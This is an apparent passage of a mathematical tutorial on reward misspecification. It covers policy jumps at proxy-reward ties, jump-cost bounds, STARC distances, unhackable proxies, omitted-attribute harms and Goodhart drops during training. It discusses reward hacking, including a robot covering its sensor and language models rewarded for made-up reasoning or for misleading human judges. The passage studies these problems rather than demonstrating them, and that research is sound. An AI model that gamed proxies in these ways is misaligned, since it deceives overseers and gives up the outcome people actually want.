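| Action value at the tie | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| New action value | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 9.01 |
| Reward that produces it | 1 | −0.009 | 0.891 | 0.01 |

No reward has changed by more than 0.01, and leaving is now the only best action in B. Raising one action value by ε never requires changing any reward by more than (1 + γ)ε, so we can make the reward changes as small as we like and leaving will still be the only best action in B. A rule that chose cleaning at the tie must therefore jump. If the rule chose leaving, raising the value of cleaning instead makes it jump too.

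Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent a jump. If the policy gives each of m tied actions a probability of 1/m, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can give one of them all the probability. Xu measures the change in the policy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. Here that distance is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

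Both proofs show that some tiny change causes a jump, not that every tiny change does. For example, adding the same amount to every reward keeps the tie, and favouring the action already chosen doesn't change the policy.

### Why the theorems apply to language models

Xu argues that ties are common for language models, although exact ties are rare in general. If so, these results apply to more than a few rewards.

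A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a finite vocabulary. Its states are the token sequences up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many states too. Every function on a finite set is continuous, so the theorems' assumptions hold even for a reward that is always 0 or 1. Such a reward also creates many ties. If a grader gives 1 for every correct answer, a correct response with sound reasoning and one with made-up reasoning get the same reward. These ties put the reward on a boundary between normal cones before anyone adjusts a weight.

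Xu assumes a discount factor γ below 1, which prevents correct responses of different lengths from tying. With γ = 0.999, for example, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 at the end of a 100-token response and 0.82 at the end of a 200-token one. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this shrinking of late rewards as a reason why discounting is impractical for language models, and uses γ = 1 instead. That restores the ties but makes 1/(1 − γ) infinite. However, because responses have a maximum length of T tokens, the argument for the first bound gives a finite constant, which is T, or 1 if only the last token earns a reward. The backwards construction also still works.

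Real models don't always succeed. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, and sound reasoning reaches it 80% of the time while a shortcut reaches it 81% of the time, the shortcut earns 0.01 more on average. A bonus slightly above 0.01 for sound reasoning would reverse their order, so a near-tie is almost as fragile as an exact one.

Xu's theorems rest on standard results, and there seems to be no published reply to them. How well they explain the behaviour of trained models is less certain. Xu acknowledges that the theory's quantitative predictions have not been systematically tested in experiments. The theorems describe exact optima, whereas a trained model spreads its probability over many tokens, and Xu also proves that rewarding randomness makes the optimal policy continuous. One supporting case, in which models learned to mislead human judges, is disputed. *Is the evidence in Language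 Models Learn to Mislead Humans* argues that much of the evidence for it may come from major bugs in the experiments.

### Flat sides, corners and curves

When an agent is scored on two outcomes, we can find the best policy by plotting the set of achievable outcomes and placing a ruler perpendicular to the reward's direction. We then slide the ruler in that direction until it is about to leave the set. The last point it touches is the outcome of the best policy. Changing the reward's direction tilts the ruler.

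If the optimal policy is at a corner of the feasible set, a small change in the proxy's reward weights leaves it there. If a line of equal proxy reward lies along a flat side, even the slightest change in the weights moves the optimum to one end of that side. On a smoothly curved boundary, the optimum moves gradually as the weights change.

The courier's polygon has flat sides and corners. For comparison, suppose a second courier can achieve any combination of speed and care with speed² + care² ≤ 100, which is a disc of radius 10. Its best point under the proxy speed + w × care is

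$$(\text{speed},\ \text{care})=\frac{10}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\,(1,\ w)$$

| w | Care, polygon | True return, polygon | Care, disc | True return, disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 14 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.66 | 6 | 14 | 5.51 | 13.85 |
| 0.34 | 6 | 14 | 3.22 | 12.69 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 10 | 3.13 | 12.63 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At w = 1/3, the first courier switches abruptly from B to C, while the second has gradually lost 1.49 of its 14.14 in true reward. By w = 0, both have lost about the same amount. The second courier starts losing reward as soon as w drops below 1, slowly at first, so anyone who tracks its care score gets an early warning.

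A designer who doesn't know the shape can tell the two cases apart by comparing optimal behaviour at two weights, one on each side of a suspected switching point, and then moving the weights closer together. When w goes from 0.334 to 0.333 instead of from 0.34 to 0.33, the first courier's care still falls by 6, but the second's falls by about 0.009 instead of 0.09.

A continuous change can still be fast. Suppose we replace the flat side between B and C with an arc from a circle of radius 100. The arc bulges out by only 0.05 at its middle, but this removes the jump. Care still falls from 6 to 0 as w goes from 0.37 to 0.30, so a designer who tests weights 0.1 apart would see almost the same drop as before. The best point moves by the radius of the curve times the angle through which the reward turns, and a flat side is the limiting case of infinite radius.

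To rule out jumps, the part of the boundary that the plausible rewards point towards must contain no straight segments. Each plausible reward then has a single best point, and by Berge's theorem that point moves continuously. Rounding off the polygon's corners wouldn't remove the jumps, because the flat sides would remain.

The achievable set of a finite decision process is a polytope, but its flat sides can be so short that it looks curved. Suppose a courier decides separately for each parcel whether to rush it or handle it carefully. The parcels' fragility, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rushing a parcel adds 1 to the speed score, and careful handling adds 2x to the care score. If the proxy gives care a weight of w, the courier handles a parcel carefully when 2wx is greater than 1. That is half the parcels at w = 1, 37.5% at w = 0.8 and none at w = 0.5. Each decision is all or nothing,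 but the decisions flip at different weights, so the courier's overall behaviour changes gradually. If every parcel were equally fragile, all the decisions would flip at the same weight.

Threshold rules like this one are common. In *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, Pokou (2026) notes that researchers have derived similar rules for inventory control and queueing, and describes them as dividing the states into regions that each have one best action. A small change in the reward normally moves the border between two regions slightly, which changes the best action only in states close to the border, where the action gap is small. Overall behaviour then changes little, unless the agent spends much of its time in those states or its choice there determines much of what happens later.

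### Objectives with several peaks

Even a smooth problem can produce jumps if it has more than one peak. Consider a car that has to pass an obstacle. Let u be its position, with −1 for passing on the left, 1 for passing on the right and 0 for hitting the obstacle. The car's score is

$$-(u^2-1)^2+h\,u$$

where h is a small bonus for keeping right. At h = 0 the two sides tie. The best position is about 1.001 when h = 0.01 and 1.06 when h = 0.5, so it hardly moves while h stays positive. When h changes from 0.01 to −0.01, it jumps to −1.001. The car can choose a side at random without losing anything at h = 0, but averaging the two positions would steer it into the obstacle.

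In a problem with many states, such a jump can occur in only one. *Poisson Tangent Limits and Critical Policy Switching for Sampled Bellman Operators* (2026) analyses a critical parameter value at which the best action in one state switches between separate branches, while the best actions in all other states remain unique and stable.

Separate peaks also make it harder to predict when an agent will switch. An agent that improves by small adjustments can stay on one peak after the other has become higher. If the car starts on the left, the left peak doesn't disappear until h reaches about 1.54, and by then the car scores 3 less than it would on the right. If h then falls, the car stays on the right until about −1.54. Comparing the heights of the two peaks would put the switch at 0 in both directions. An agent can't get stuck this way within a convex achievable set when the return is linear,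 because there are no lower peaks.

The same problem arises if the achievable set has a dent, for example because the agent can't mix its policies. As the reward changes, the best point moves along the boundary on one side of the dent and then jumps across it.

Some nonlinear objectives make the change gradual instead. If the first courier's average speed and care had diminishing returns, so that the objective was √speed + w × √care, the courier would mix B and C instead of jumping from B to C. Its care score would fall gradually from 6 at w = 0.29 to 3.2 at w = 0.2 and 0.9 at w = 0.1. This happens because the curved objective has a single best point for each w, even on a flat side.

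### When a jump does no harm

Suppose the courier can take either of two streets to the same address, with the same speed and care. The proxy reward is the same for both, so a tiny change in it could move the courier from one street to the other. By Xu's measure this is a jump of 0.5 or more, but the true reward is also the same for both streets, so the switch doesn't lower it. Many ties between a language model's outputs may be like this, such as the choice between "so" and "therefore".

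A tie matters when the proxy omits something that distinguishes the tied policies. Their proxy returns are equal, so any difference in true return must come from the omitted part. For the courier, this part is (1 − w) × care. At w = 1/3, it is worth 4 under B and 0 under C, which accounts for the whole loss of 4 when the courier switches from B to C.

Xu gives a version of this test for single actions. It treats the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. A policy that is optimal for the training reward is not optimal for the true reward if some action in some state meets three conditions:

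- The action is also optimal under the training reward.
- Taking it once, and then following the policy, would raise the return from the missing part.
- The policy has some chance of reaching the state.

The last condition excludes many ties, such as a tie in room B for a robot that always starts in room A and cleans there. Zhang and colleagues make a similar allowance when they measure the smallest action gap, because states that don't affect the objective could otherwise reduce the gap to zero.

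A proxy can be unsafe even without a jump. On the disc, lowering w from 1 to 0 reduces true return by 4.14 without a jump, slightly more than the first courier loses when it switches from B to C.

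## How to estimate the true reward lost at a change of policy

A jump in behaviour can lose none of the true return, as when the courier switches streets, or it can lose a large share of it. Designers usually can't measure the true return of every policy, but at a switching point they only need to know the proxy's error for the two policies with equal proxy return.

### The jump-cost identity

Let a policy's proxy error be its true return minus its proxy return. The error is positive if the proxy underrates the policy and negative if the proxy overrates it. For any two policies, the true return lost by moving from the old one to the new one is

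$$J_{\text{true}}(\text{old})-J_{\text{true}}(\text{new})=\big[\text{error}(\text{old})-\text{error}(\text{new})\big]-\big[J_{\text{proxy}}(\text{new})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\text{old})\big]$$

At a switching point the two proxy returns are equal, so the second bracket is zero:

$$\text{jump cost}=\text{error}(\text{old})-\text{error}(\text{new})$$

For the courier, this error is the omitted part of the reward described earlier, (1 − w) × care.

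| Switch | w | Error on old policy | Error on new policy | Jump cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to C | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B to A | 4/3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |

Both losses match the differences between the policies' true returns. The first can also be written as (1 − 1/3) × 6 = 4, the missing weight on care times the care given up. The designer can read how much care the courier gives up from the bend in the best proxy return, and then only has to estimate the true weight on care. If that weight is between 0.8 and 1.2, the true reward lost at the jump at w = 1/3 is between 2.8 and 5.2.

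*All I know is Goodhart*, a blog post, splits the true objective into proxy and error in the same way, but compares a default policy with the proxy's optimum. The optimum is worse than the default only if the error falls by more than the proxy return rises. At a switching point the proxy return doesn't rise, so any fall in the error is a loss of true reward. The post also shows that knowing an error exists is not enough to correct for it. If errors in opposite directions are equally likely, they cancel out on average, and an agent can do no better than maximise the proxy.

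In the switch from B to C, the proxy return equals the true return for C and is 4 too low for B. Adding 4 to every proxy return would make it correct for B and 4 too high for C without changing any rankings, so the loss depends only on the difference between the two errors. Designers normally check a proxy against behaviour they have already seen, which keeps the error on the current policy small. A large loss then requires a large error on the new policy, which designers know least about.

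If both policies can be run, people can score sample episodes from each. Suppose true scores vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 5, and people score 100 episodes of each policy. The standard error of the difference in mean scores is then about 0.7. That is small enough to detect a loss of 4 in true reward, but a measured loss of 1 could easily be noise.

### A bound from the largest error

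Sometimes nobody knows which policy the agent will switch to. A limit on the errors in the reward still gives a limit on the loss. Suppose the true and proxy rewards differ by at most ε for every action in every state. A policy's discounted frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its proxy error is at most ε/(1 − γ) in either direction. In the worst case, the proxy underrates the old policy by that amount and overrates the new one by the same amount, which gives

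$$J_{\text{true}}(\text{old})-J_{\text{true}}(\text{new})\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound holds whenever the new policy's proxy return is at least as high as the old one's. If the old policy is the best under the true reward and the new one is the best under the proxy, the bound covers the whole loss from optimising the proxy, however many switching points lie between the two rewards.

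A policy jump therefore loses little true return when the proxy is close to the true reward, because the maximum loss shrinks in proportion to ε. For example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and proxy errors of up to 0.01 can reduce the true return by at most 2.

On a straight line from the true reward to some other reward, we can be more exact. If two policies tie at a fraction t of the way along, then

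$$\text{jump cost}=\frac{t}{1-t}\times\text{the new policy's advantage under the other reward}$$

In the courier example, the reward changes from speed + care at t = 0 to speed alone at t = 1, and the optimal policy switches from B to C at t = 2/3. C is faster than B by 2, and a switch at t = 2/3 loses twice as much true reward as it gains in speed, so the loss is 2 × 2 = 4. In Karwowski and colleagues' two-state example, the switch comes at t ≈ 0.89. The new policy gains only 0.15 under R2 but loses 1.16 under the true reward, nearly eight times as much. If the switch came at t = 0.1, the loss would be only a ninth of the gain.

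The general bound is often loose. The courier example has no states or discounting, so the largest error on any policy replaces ε/(1 − γ). At w = 1/3 this error is 6, for A and for guarding the parcels, so the bound is 12, while the true reward lost is 4. The bound allows for errors in opposite directions, but this proxy underestimates the true reward by 0 to 6 on every policy, so no switch could lose more than 6. The bound is also loose because the two policies with an error of 6 are not involved in the switch from B to C.

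A tighter version for decision processes uses the spread of the errors and the amount of behaviour that changes:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\text{old})-J_{\text{true}}(\text{new})\;\le\;\frac{e_{\max}-e_{\min}}{2}\sum_{s,a}\big|\eta_{\text{old}}(s,a)-\eta_{\text{new}}(s,a)\big|$$

where e is the true reward minus the proxy reward for a single action in a single state. When the cleaning robot abandons room B at r = 0.9, the errors run from 0 to 0.1 and the frequencies change by 4.5 + 5 + 0.5 = 10 in total. The tighter bound is 0.5, which is exactly what the robot loses. The general bound gives 2.

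Without extra information of this kind, 2ε/(1 − γ) is the tightest possible bound on the loss. If a single state has two actions with true rewards ε and −ε, and the proxy gives 0 for both, the actions tie under the proxy. Switching from the better action to the worse one then loses 2ε at every step, for a discounted total of 2ε/(1 − γ).

### Low average error is not enough

The bound depends on the largest error anywhere. Developers who learn a reward function from data usually measure the average error on that data, which can be tiny even when the largest error is big.

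Suppose the cleaning robot has a third action, covering its dirt sensor, which keeps it in the same room and has a true reward of 0. This action makes up one in every thousand steps in the training data. The learned reward gives 1.05 for covering the sensor and is right about everything else, so its average error on that data is about 0.001. An agent that optimises the learned reward covers the sensor at every step, because that earns a learned return of 10.5 and cleaning earns 10. The agent's true return falls from 10 to 0.

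More generally, an average error of δ allows an error of δ/p on an action that makes up a share p of the data. If the robot had covered its sensor in only one step per million, the same loss would have been possible with an average error of about one in a million. A low average error therefore limits the loss only for policies that take actions about as often as they appear in the data, and training may move the agent away from such policies.

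Fluri and colleagues put this result in the subtitle of a 2025 paper on the perils of optimising learned reward functions: "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is the gap between the best achievable true return and the true return the agent gets. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Fluri and colleagues divide this gap by the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. On that scale, the robot with the covered sensor has a regret of 1, the highest possible.

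A held-out test set shows a learned reward's accuracy only on the test set's own distribution, and optimising the reward changes the distribution (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023, *STARC*). Scoring new samples from the trained policy addresses this more directly, because those samples come from the behaviour that the learned reward has selected.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

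The entry-by-entry difference between two reward functions can be a misleading measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its entries a lot but leaves the rankings unchanged. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for cleaning are very close, but they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

Potential shaping causes a less obvious problem. It gives each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for the Φ of the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. If we set Φ to 10 in room A and 0 in room B, the robot's true reward changes like this:

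| | Clean A | Leave A | Clean B | Leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After shaping | 0 | −10 | 1 | 9 |

The reward in the second row lowers every policy's return by exactly 5, so "clean wherever it is" is still the best policy, even though the robot seems to be rewarded for leaving room B. No true reward is lost, but the raw difference has ε = 10, which gives a useless bound of 200. The proxy with r = 0.8 differs from the true reward by only 0.2 in one entry, yet it changes the best policy.

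The projected angle solves this problem. We project both reward vectors onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ, which removes shaping and added constants. We then measure the angle between the projected vectors, which does not depend on their scale. Karwowski and colleagues state that the angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For the robot, the shaped reward is 0° from the true reward, while the proxy is 2.1° from it when r = 0.95, 4.3° at the switching point r = 0.9, and 8.9° when r = 0.8.

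The angle also gives an upper limit on the jump cost. At a tie, moving from one policy to the other leaves the proxy return unchanged, so the move is perpendicular to the proxy. If the true reward is at an angle θ from the proxy, it can't point along the move by more than sin θ times its own length:

$$\text{jump cost}\;\le\;\lVert R_{\text{true}}\rVert\;\times\;\lVert \eta_{\text{old}}-\eta_{\text{new}}\rVert\;\times\;\sin\theta$$

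Here R is the projected reward and the double bars stand for ordinary length. The limit is exact if the achievable set is two-dimensional, as in both our examples. For the courier we can use the speed-care plane instead, as long as we measure every length and angle in that plane.

| Switch | Length of true reward | Distance between policies | Angle | Jump cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier, B to C | 1.41 | 6.32 | 26.6° | 4 |
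| Courier, B to A | 1.41 | 5 | 8.1° | 1 |
| Robot abandons room B | 1 | 6.75 | 4.3° | 0.5 |

The distances in the table are similar, so most of the variation in true reward lost comes from the angle. The robot changes its behaviour as drastically as the courier does, but at a proxy close to the true reward.

Designers rarely know the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly from a slow but reliable measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. They also prove a test for any pair of policies, which their stopping rule for training uses. Some reward within an angle θ of the proxy reverses the proxy's ranking of the pair if and only if the proxy gain, divided by the distance between the policies, is less than sin θ times the length of the projected proxy. When the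 policies tie on the proxy, the gain is zero, so any uncertainty about the angle leaves open which policy is better.

The projected angle belongs to a family of measures that Skalse and colleagues call STARC metrics, short for standardised reward comparison. A STARC metric works in three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average.
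2. Divide by the size of the result, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to do the first step is to take the reward for an action, add the discounted value of the next state under a fixed policy, and subtract the value of the current state under the same policy. With a policy that chooses at random, both rows of the shaping table become 0.5 for cleaning and −0.5 for leaving. This method needs only samples from the environment, so it also works when the transition probabilities are unknown.

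Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the true return lost when the proxy ranks the new policy at least as high as the old one. For every STARC metric, the loss is at most a constant times the distance between the proxy and the true reward, times the range of possible true returns. For some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. The constants depend on the environment, so the distance alone isn't enough to calculate how much return could be lost. The worst case also includes pairs of policies that an optimal agent would never choose between. For example, at r = 0.95 the robot's proxy is at a positive distance from the true reward, but optimising it loses no true return.

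In experiments on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random decision processes with 32 states and 4 actions, the earlier measures EPIC and DARD had correlations of 0.778 and 0.782 with regret. A comparable STARC metric reached 0.856, and a variant that adds up absolute differences instead of squares reached 0.873.

Estimates for large problems are rougher. On a simulated robot arm, the sampled distance between the original reward and one that differed only by shaping was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The distance between the original reward and its exact negative was 1.71, when it should have been 2. Sampling still ranked the five rewards in the test in the expected order, so sampled distances seem more useful for comparing candidate proxies than for deciding whether one is close enough.

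### Can a proxy be guaranteed not to mislead?

An incomplete proxy is still safe if raising its return never lowers the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable. It defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if they rank some two policies in strictly opposite orders.

One can prove that no useful unhackable proxy exists if the agent can choose any policy. Unless the true reward is constant, the only unhackable proxies rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same return. From a point inside the achievable set, the agent can move slightly in any direction, so if two rewards point in different directions, some small move raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because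 those sets also contain points with room to move in every direction.

For example, at w = 0.9 the courier's proxy ranks its five ways of working in the correct order. But a courier that follows B on 70% of mornings and C on the rest gets a proxy return of 12.38 and a true return of 12.8, while policy A gets a proxy return of 12.1 and a true return of 13. The mixture has the higher proxy return and A has the higher true return, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair.

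The result changes if the agent can choose from only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of the policies have different occupancy measures, there is always a non-constant, unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. To find one, we can rotate the reward until the first pair of policies ties. In the courier example without mixtures, the first tie as w falls from 1 is between A and C, at w = 2/3. The proxy there doesn't reverse any pair, so it is unhackable. Just below 2/3, it ranks C above A and becomes hackable.

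The paper's example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where the attic, bedroom and kitchen each have a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. As a rule of thumb, a proxy can leave out details if all of them together matter no more than any single detail it keeps. A realistic task has many small details, so this condition is hard to meet.

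The impossibility result is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. Under the definition, a trivial reversal counts the same as a disastrous one. The courier's reversal at w = 0.9 involves a difference of only 0.2 in true return, and the errors range from 0 to 0.9, so no reversal at that weight can lose more than 0.9. The best policy is still B. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals above some minimum loss of true return, which would bring the definition closer to what designers need to know.

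### Features the proxy leaves out

Some proxies ignore a feature, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A comment on *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example in which the true return is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and the two features share a resource, so x + y can't exceed 20. The agent starts with x = 2 and y = 10, for a true return of 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the spare resource and lifts the true return to 30. Raising x further reduces y, and the true return falls to 20 at x = 20 and y = 0.

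This loss results from a jump. If the proxy were x + v × y, with neither feature allowed to go below zero, the best choice would be all y for any v above 1 and all x for any v below 1. The true return would fall from 40 to 20 as v drops below 1. The identity gives the same loss, (2 − 1) × 20 = 20. Lowering v further, to zero, would not reduce the true return any more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the general problem. Their model has the following parts:

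- The world has several attributes that people value, and true utility rises with every one of them.
- A resource limit restricts the combinations that are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the resource.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor.
- The proxy rises with the attributes it mentions and ignores at least one other.
- The agent changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

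By their first theorem, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor if this process settles on a final state. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

That may not be a bad outcome. In the small example, a proxy of y alone drives x to zero and reaches the best possible true return, 40. By the second theorem, every incomplete proxy does harm if and only if, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Harm here means that optimising the proxy pushes utility below any chosen level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The small example fails the condition because giving up x for y always raises the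 true return. The condition typically holds when each attribute adds less utility per unit of resource the more of it there is.

The floor on y determines how low the true return can fall. In the small example, an agent maximising x would end with a true return of 10 if y could fall to −10, and −30 if y could fall to −50.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

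With scores of zero or more, the proxy's optimum has a true utility of 14.1, compared with 20 for an even split. The possible scores lie on a curved surface, so the optimum does not jump when the proxy's weights change. Giving each missing attribute a weight of 0.1 raises true utility slightly, to 15.5, and a weight of 0.5 raises it to 19.0. The example shows the decline in true utility but not unlimited loss, because its scores cannot fall below zero.

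One objection is that the model has trade-offs built in. Real agents choose actions that each affect many features at once. Among the states that are easy to reach, the things people value often rise and fall together, and sacrificing one of them gets harder as the proxy covers more of the others. For example, a recommender may be unable to raise engagement quality much without also improving well-being.

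We can add this to the small example by requiring x and y to stay within a distance d of each other. An agent that maximises x then reaches a true return of 30 − d/2, and the best possible is 30 + d/2, so leaving out y lowers the true return by exactly d. With the same error in the proxy, the agent loses 1 when d is 1 and 20, as before, when d is 20.

If the objection is right, the theorem's unlimited losses don't describe current agents well, but its basic argument still applies. An agent at the proxy's optimum has already traded omitted features for mentioned ones wherever it can, so the limits on what it can do, rather than the proxy, protect the omitted features. Good results from a weak agent are therefore poor evidence about a stronger one trained on the same proxy. We can't derive from the model whether designers can improve proxies faster than agents learn to separate the features,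 because that is an empirical question.

The model can help in choosing which attributes to include in a proxy first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of resource. They prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves true utility near the current state, if the agent wastes nothing. An agent that keeps every omitted attribute constant also avoids the loss, because the proxy error then stays the same, but it is difficult to make an agent do this for attributes that nobody has listed.

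### When a loss is a catastrophe

Whether the courier is still worth having after it switches to C depends on the true return the firm would get without it, which the jump cost of 4 doesn't measure. C returns 10, so the courier is still an improvement if the firm would get 9 without it, but it now does harm if the firm would get 12.

Marklund and colleagues build their definition on this comparison. Their baseline value is the true return if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below the baseline is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase is harmful too, so they add a second reference point. The orthogonal value is the true return when the world follows a course that has nothing to do with what people want. The degree of catastrophe is how far performance has dropped from the first value towards the second:

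$$\text{degree}=\frac{V_{\text{baseline}}-V_{\text{agent}}}{V_{\text{baseline}}-V_{\text{orthogonal}}}$$

If the firm's baseline is 12 and its orthogonal value is 0, the switch to C has a degree of about 0.17. (The agent's value is an average over everything the designers are uncertain about, including which policy training will produce, so the definition grades a way of designing agents and not a single run.)

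The researchers illustrate the two values on a 48-by-48 grid where people gradually move towards a good location. The orthogonal value is 0, and the baseline is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvement people would go on to make. In the building game Minecraft, they compare a city that players have built over a long time with a world of random blocks. Losing the city would undo that work, but the random world would still be better than one designed to horrify its owner. They therefore don't measure catastrophe against the worst possible return, which would describe a malicious agent.

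The orthogonal value is the hardest part to estimate. It is formally defined as the value of the course of events with the shortest computer program among those unrelated to human preferences, so it depends on the programming language. The argument that such a course of events would be catastrophic in Minecraft is informal. The baseline is easier to estimate and is often enough to decide whether an agent whose policy has jumped should stay in use.

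## How true reward changes during training, and when to stop

Training moves an agent gradually toward the proxy's optimal policy, and the agent's true return can be higher along the way than at the end. In that case, designers can get a better agent from the same proxy by stopping early, if they can tell when to stop.

### Steepest ascent and deflection

Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, in which the policy moves through the achievable set in the direction that raises proxy return fastest per unit of distance. Inside the set, it moves in a straight line in the proxy's direction. At the boundary, some action's frequency has reached zero and can't go lower, so the path bends. It then follows the boundary in the possible direction closest to the proxy's, and bends again at each new face until no direction raises proxy return.

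If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, true return always rises along the first straight stretch of the path. After a bend, the path can point more than 90° away from the true reward, in which case true return falls.

Suppose the courier starts by choosing each of its five ways of working equally often. That gives a speed of 4.4 and a care score of 4.8.

| w | Point on the path | Speed | Care | Proxy return | True return |
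|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Start | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.36 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | Boundary | 8.15 | 5.55 | 9.26 | 13.7 |
| 0.2 | End (C) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Start | 4.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | Boundary | 7.52 | 6.36 | 10.7 | 13.88 |
| 0.5 | End (B) | 8 | 6 | 11 | 14 |

With w = 0.2, the courier reaches the edge between B and C. It can then raise its proxy return only by moving towards C, which loses 3 points of care for each point of speed gained, and its true return falls. With w = 0.5, it reaches the edge between A and B and moves towards B. This loses 3 points of care for every 4 points of speed gained, and its true return rises.

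The difference depends on the direction perpendicular to the edge. For the edge from B to C, this direction is 18.4°, between the proxy at 11.3° and the true reward at 45°, so proxy return and true return are higher at opposite ends of the edge. For the edge from A to B, it is 53.1°, above both the proxy at 26.6° and the true reward, so both returns are higher at B. In general, true return can fall along a face only if the true reward is farther from the proxy than the perpendicular to that face is, so drops are less likely when the proxy is close to the true reward.

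Drops in true return also become more likely as training goes on. Suppose w is 0.3 and the courier starts with a higher care score, at (4.4, 6). Its true return is 13.74 when it reaches the edge from A to B, rises to 14 at B, and falls to 10 as it moves towards C. On these three stretches, its proxy return rises by 1.04, 0.62 and 0.03 per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rate never increases under steepest ascent. If a later stretch were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would climb faster than the earlier stretch. The set is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have taken it. A falling rate means the path is turning away from the proxy's direction, so it points away from more of the rewards that could be the true one.

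Near a switching point, the drop in true return comes very late in training. Starting from the even mixture, a courier trained with w = 0.34 and one trained with w = 0.33 both reach a true return of 13.99. The first then settles at B, with a true return of 14. The second continues to C and ends with 10. As it moves to C, its proxy return rises by only 0.02, which is 0.5% of the total improvement in its proxy return. An agent whose training stops slightly short of the optimum may therefore never show a jump that the theory predicts for optimal policies.

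The paper's two-state example fits this account, since true return drops for R2, the proxy farther from the true reward.

### How often true return falls

To see how common these drops are, Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in four kinds of environment:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells
- grids with a cliff along one side, where each move next to the cliff has a 50% chance of ending in a fall
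- decision processes with random transitions, 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions
- branching trees with a depth of 2 to 9

In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random and set some entries to zero. They used one as the true reward and took ten proxies from the line between the two.

The experiments varied optimisation pressure in two ways, both controlled by a number α. Under maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises its reward plus α times a measure of how random its policy is. Under Boltzmann rationality, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*/α), where Q* is the optimal action value. In both cases, a large α produces a nearly random policy and a small α produces a nearly optimal one. Optimisation pressure is defined as e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1.

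The experiment produced 30,400 data points, one for each proxy under each kind of pressure. True return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of them. Most of those drops were small, since their sizes roughly followed an exponential distribution.

The normalised drop height is the highest true return during training minus the final one, after rescaling returns so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. For the courier with w = 0.2, it is 3.7/14, or about 0.26. The main text of the published paper uses this definition, but an appendix reverses the subtraction, as did the main text of the first version, which Karwowski and colleagues released in October 2023. The reversed measure can never be positive, so it is inconsistent with the 19.3% figure, which is the share of cases where the measure is above zero.

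Further experiments on random decision processes varied one feature at a time:

| Feature | Correlation with drop height |
|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 |
| Sparsity of the reward | −0.09 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.07 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Number of states | −0.01 |

The angle's correlation with drop height is 0.29, so it accounts for only about 8% of the variation. One reason is that a drop also depends on which faces the path meets. Closer proxies reached their peak later, with a correlation of −0.34 between distance and peak position. The number of states had no clear effect, even in a second run with larger environments, so there is no sign here that larger problems are safer. The paper calls the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but a correlation of −0.06 is tiny even if it isn't due to chance.

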